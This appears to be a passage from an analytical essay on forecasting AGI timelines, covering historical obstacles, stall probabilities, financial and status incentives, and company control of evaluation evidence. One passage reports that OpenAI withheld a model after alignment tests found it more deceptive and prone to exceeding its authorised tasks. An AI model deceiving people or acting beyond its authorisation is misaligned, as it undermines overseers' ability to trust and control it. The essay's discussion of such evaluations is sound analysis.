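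In 2021, Mitchell listed fluent conversation among the hardest challenges. Marcus listed problems that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't solve, and each list was out of date once the next model came out. The Riemann hypothesis had resisted mathematicians for 167 years. In each case, developers used larger models, more training and more computing power, and nobody had to discover a separate theory of common sense or mathematical insight.

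80,000 Hours describes the same pattern in training methods. Companies first scaled up next-word prediction, then moved on to training with human feedback, and after that to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Each method ran into diminishing returns, but overall progress continued because another method was ready.

This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who declares an obstacle permanent. It is weaker evidence that every obstacle will be overcome soon, because a list of solved problems leaves out the unsolved ones. Driverless car projects had plenty of money and talent, but rare situations on the road still delayed them for a decade.

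### Allowing for what nobody has listed

The table can't list an obstacle that nobody anticipates, so ruling out all the known candidates would still leave much of this risk. It would reduce the risk somewhat, because a thorough search might have turned up any other serious problem.

A forecaster can account for a possible hidden obstacle by widening the range of dates or by estimating the probability of a stall separately. Suppose someone expects AGI in three years, with about a two-in-three chance that it will take between 1.8 and 5 years. The table compares that forecast with a wider one (a two-in-three chance of 1.1 to 8.2 years) and with one that adds a 25% chance of a stall lasting at least ten years. The numbers are invented, and the ranges follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

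| Forecast | Chance of AGI within one year | Median wait | Chance of waiting over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 3 years | 1% |
| Wider range | 14% | 3 years | 11% |
| Original with a 25% chance of a stall | 1% | 3.7 years | 26% |

Widening the range makes a long wait more likely, but it also raises the chance of AGI within a year from 1% to 14%, and worry about a hidden obstacle is no reason to expect AGI sooner. A wide range suits someone who is unsure whether progress will be faster or slower than expected, but it doesn't represent the specific possibility that a hidden obstacle will slow progress.

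Adding a stall represents that possibility directly, but somebody has to choose its probability. One starting point is Laplace's rule, which estimates the next attempt's chance of success as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n attempts. If AI companies have found a new method all three times they needed one, their chance of finding the next is 4/5, so the chance of a stall is 20%. If the count also includes four earlier approaches that Mitchell describes as disappointments (the perceptron, symbolic AI, expert systems and the second round of neural networks), there are three successes in seven attempts, and the chance of a stall is 5/9, or 56%. Neither count is obviously right, and with a 56% chance of a stall, the median wait would be more than ten years.

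A single probability also leaves out how long the stall would last. According to Brooks, steam engines ran for 57 years before anyone thought of the separate condenser that made them efficient. Modern AI has far more people and money behind it, but growth in both may slow. 80,000 Hours expects that if current growth continues, AI will use a huge share of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff by 2032, and the next leap might then require a model that costs $1 trillion or more to train. An obstacle that appeared in 2033 might therefore take much longer to overcome than one that appeared in 2028, when the research effort would still be growing rapidly.

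The remaining approach is to look for signs of slowing and keep the forecast unchanged if there are none. Mowshowitz emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, though METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Early in 2026, the forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the public trend would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing. In November, METR's estimate still amounted to about tenfold growth a year.

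How reassuring this is depends on whether the measurements would detect the obstacle. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% chance that a serious obstacle exists. If it would have had a 50% chance of slowing the measured trends by now, seeing no slowdown lowers the estimate to 18%. If the obstacle mainly affects open-ended work that nobody measures, it might have had only a 5% chance of showing up, and the estimate falls only to 29%. Most of the public trends come from short tasks with clear answers. Evaluators could improve the chance of detection by giving models the same open-ended job for six months and comparing their work at the end with their work at the start.

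## Do money and status bend today's forecasts?

An honest forecast can be wrong because of an unforeseen obstacle. Money and status can also lead forecasters to publish an AGI date that benefits them, or to believe in one. This is happening today if people who gain from short timelines predict AGI sooner than equally well-informed people who don't gain from them.

The comparison has to be between equally well-informed people because employees of AI companies might expect AGI early for reasons other than pay. They have used models that the public hasn't seen, and people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to apply for such jobs.

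### Patrons and promises in the 1960s

Bender thinks "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, because McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label in 1955 that would appeal to the foundation they were asking for money. The US military soon became the field's main funder. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in the Communications of the ACM article *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* that ARPA, a Defense Department research agency, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, which didn't have to compete formally for it or commit to specific results. Because AI had few sponsors and little to sell, Haigh thinks its health depended on persuading those sponsors that spectacular success was close.

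Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, argues that Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions led ARPA to fund them and other AI pioneers at unprecedented levels. ARPA funding is doubtful as a motive, though, because Simon spoke in November 1957 and ARPA was founded in 1958. Haigh adds that Carnegie, where the two men worked, did not at first receive money on the scale of MIT and Stanford. When Bellman mocked the predictions, Simon and Newell replied that they wanted "some intellectual leaders in our society" to prepare for developments only a decade away. They were seeking attention, which can lead to money, but they may also have meant what they said.

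Better evidence of financial pressure comes from later in the period. Garvey quotes Moravec's explanation for the exaggeration Winston recalled. Moravec said that researchers who had promised ARPA far too much felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. ARPA eventually cut some contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. The pressure to keep promising more can't explain the predictions of 1957 and 1960, since none of those promises had failed yet.

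Haigh sees the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. He notes that over-optimistic predictions about computer graphics and databases from the same era eventually came true. ARPA funded graphics research as well as AI. Dependence on patrons may help explain why researchers made bold promises, but it doesn't explain why the promises about AI failed while others came true.

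### The money at stake now

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. That is about 40,000 times what one of those $2 million contracts paid in a year, or perhaps 5,000 times after inflation. The shares rose 17% that day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, by Bloomberg's count, though the total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

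Forecast dates affect what such investments are worth. If investors value a profit 15% less for each year they must wait (an invented figure), a profit from AGI three years away is worth more than five times as much today as the same profit fifteen years away. Anyone selling shares therefore gains if buyers believe the shorter timeline. Donovan (2025), a supporter of fusion energy, recognises the pitch from that field, where utopia is always "just one round of investment away". Bender says more bluntly, in UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), that what companies mean by AI is "venture capitalists, please give us money".

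A company that signs a 30-year lease on a data centre loses money if demand disappoints, so it has an incentive not to overestimate demand. Such spending commitments are therefore some evidence that executives believe their own optimistic forecasts. But executives could expect strong demand for ordinary AI products without expecting AGI.

### Do people with a stake give earlier dates?

The forecasts already described do not line up neatly with financial interest.

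| Forecaster | Position | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | Runs Anthropic | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks by early 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Runs Google DeepMind | AGI in about 2028 or 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Researcher at Google DeepMind | Full automation, median 2040 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Independent forecasting group | 35 to 65% chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028 |
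| Patel, November 2026 | Podcaster | Best human experts matched in every field by 2030 |
| Metaculus, January 2026 | Public forecasting site | Strong AGI in November 2033 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Universities and companies | Machines better and cheaper at every task, median 2047 |

Erdil and Hassabis work for the same company, but their forecasts are more than ten years apart. Lifland and colleagues don't sell AI, yet their forecast is at least as short as Hassabis's. This comparison is rough because the forecasts have different targets and the forecasters are not a random sample. The independent forecasters also have interests. Lifland's group is best known for *AI 2027*, and its reputation would suffer if AGI took much longer to arrive.

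Surveys of researchers could provide a cleaner test. They usually invite people who have published at leading conferences, including both academics and company employees, but the headline medians combine the two groups. Even if the employees gave earlier dates, the reason might be what they had seen of unreleased models rather than their pay, so a survey would have to ask about that too.

The survey median of 2047 is about two decades later than the company leaders' dates. Researchers have made large errors in the other direction, so this gap doesn't measure the leaders' bias. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about the past 18 months, while superforecasters, the public and most researchers expected too little. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed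 $100 billion by July. Someone who ignored the leaders because of their financial interest and trusted superforecasters instead would have made worse predictions.

This result gives less reason to trust AGI dates. Leaders can often predict the next six months well because they have already seen the models their companies are about to release, but they have no such advantage when predicting several years ahead. They can also raise money in 2026 by promising AGI in 2029, without the risk of quick embarrassment that comes with a false prediction about next spring.

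Rapid progress can also hide a bias. Suppose an executive privately expects a score to rise by 20 points but tells investors it will rise by 30. If progress unexpectedly speeds up and the score rises by 30, the exaggeration will look like an accurate forecast. AI progress sped up during the period Todd examined, so we can't infer from the leaders' good results how accurate they would be in a slower period.

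Another test is whether a person's forecast changes when their financial interest does. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares by refusing. His median date for AGI was 2027 shortly before he left and 2028 a year afterwards. If his pay had caused his short timeline, his forecast should have moved much further. But he is only one person, and he soon had a public reputation for short timelines to protect.

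### Is danger good advertising?

Some critics think AI companies profit even from warnings about their products. Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender made this argument in a September 2026 essay for MIT Technology Review, which appeared in Turkish as Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026). They argue that terms such as "superintelligence" and "rogue models" advertise software as superhuman and help companies escape responsibility by blaming their products for what the companies do.

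Gebru and Bender cite hacking incidents that involved companies' models, claimed breakthroughs in mathematics, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic warning that it and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. They say experts who looked closely found that poor security was behind the hacking and that the mathematics was less novel than advertised. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later makes it much harder to dismiss AI's mathematics as marketing.

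In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. A technology that could destroy humanity sounds important enough to deserve enormous investment. The danger also gives people who consider themselves responsible a reason to build it before someone worse does. The AI Now Institute similarly argues that the people who speak loudest about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

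Warnings about foreign competition have raised money for AI before. Garvey describes how Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, gave a speech in Tokyo in 1981 that praised Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and called for more international cooperation. He then toured American computer science departments, at his own expense, to warn of the threat from Japan. In a 1983 book, he and Pamela McCorduck called for a large American programme in response, and the Defense Department soon started one worth a billion dollars. Someone at one of the programme's conferences said it was already a success because "We've got the money."

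A warning that is good for business can still be true. Seymour himself accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon's warning, believe what they say. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, sets aside whether the industry's claims are accurate. He objects that the claims concentrate power and resources in AI companies and leave the public little say, an objection that someone who expects AGI in 2028 could share.

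### Warnings that cost something

Warnings are more credible when the speaker gives something up to make them. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic two months before it sold shares to the public. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, is unimpressed, noting that Coxon had worked there for only four months. But leaving so early may have cost Coxon money, because start-ups commonly let employees keep shares only after a year. If Anthropic had such a rule, Coxon left with none. In early October, Digital Market Reports reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned.

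People who resign can gain rewards too, including fame, speaking invitations and jobs at organisations that share their concerns. News coverage of resignations is also one-sided, since an employee who leaves because AGI seems far away is unlikely to make headlines.

Companies have also made some decisions that could hurt their business. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Those findings could make customers less willing to trust the product with their work. Still, OpenAI had a newer model on sale in November, so the lost business may have been small.

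On 30 November, eleven days after the share sale, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A delay can put a company behind its competitors, but it can also make the company look careful to governments and customers. Four days later, the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune. Other news could have caused the rise, but the price gives no sign that investors punished Anthropic for the delay. The AI Futures Project's median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

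At most, these sacrifices show that people believe their own warnings. Someone who gives up a salary because they believe AGI is near can be just as wrong about the date as someone paid to promise it.

### Biases that have nothing to do with pay

People can also gain or lose friends, status and self-respect through their forecasts. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews, a former journalist, describes attending a 2015 effective altruism conference that was full of talk about AI risk. He wrote a critical article, which he now considers badly mistaken. He thought of himself as a "grumpy empiricist" and distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He also assumed that banks, insurers and most computer scientists would be preparing if the concern were serious. Those institutions may have been waiting for signals from one another, or may have had little reason to make forecasts.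 Matthews thinks that much of the world, especially academia, still shares his old bias.

He now trusts the people he met there much more, and he works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk. Many of those people built careers on the expectation that AI would become extremely important. They were right, but their careers also make it harder for them to conclude that AGI is decades away, and people in such a community can see a long timeline as complacent.

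Sceptics have similar reasons not to change their minds. A critic who has said for years that language models are a dead end would have to admit a public mistake. Fear of looking foolish can push forecasts in either direction, depending on the audience. A university scientist may risk ridicule by predicting AGI in three years, while an employee of an AI company may risk it by predicting AGI in thirty.

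### Who controls the evidence?

Companies can influence other people's forecasts by deciding which evidence outsiders see. Anthropic justified redacting most of the key evidence in METR's assessment by saying that the details could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they rested partly on redacted material. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny.

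METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that a risk report Anthropic published in February did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission to see its data has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

Anthropic's public statements have not always exaggerated its progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor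 of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

A company trying only to impress investors would have advertised the possibility of a larger speed-up. But a company can also gain by looking less advanced, since signs of rapid progress may bring closer scrutiny. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

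Outsiders therefore can't correct for a company's interests by adding a few years to its forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, METR's November assessment led many people to shorten their timelines. Those people may have no financial interest in AGI, but their forecasts now depend partly on evidence that only Anthropic and METR have seen.
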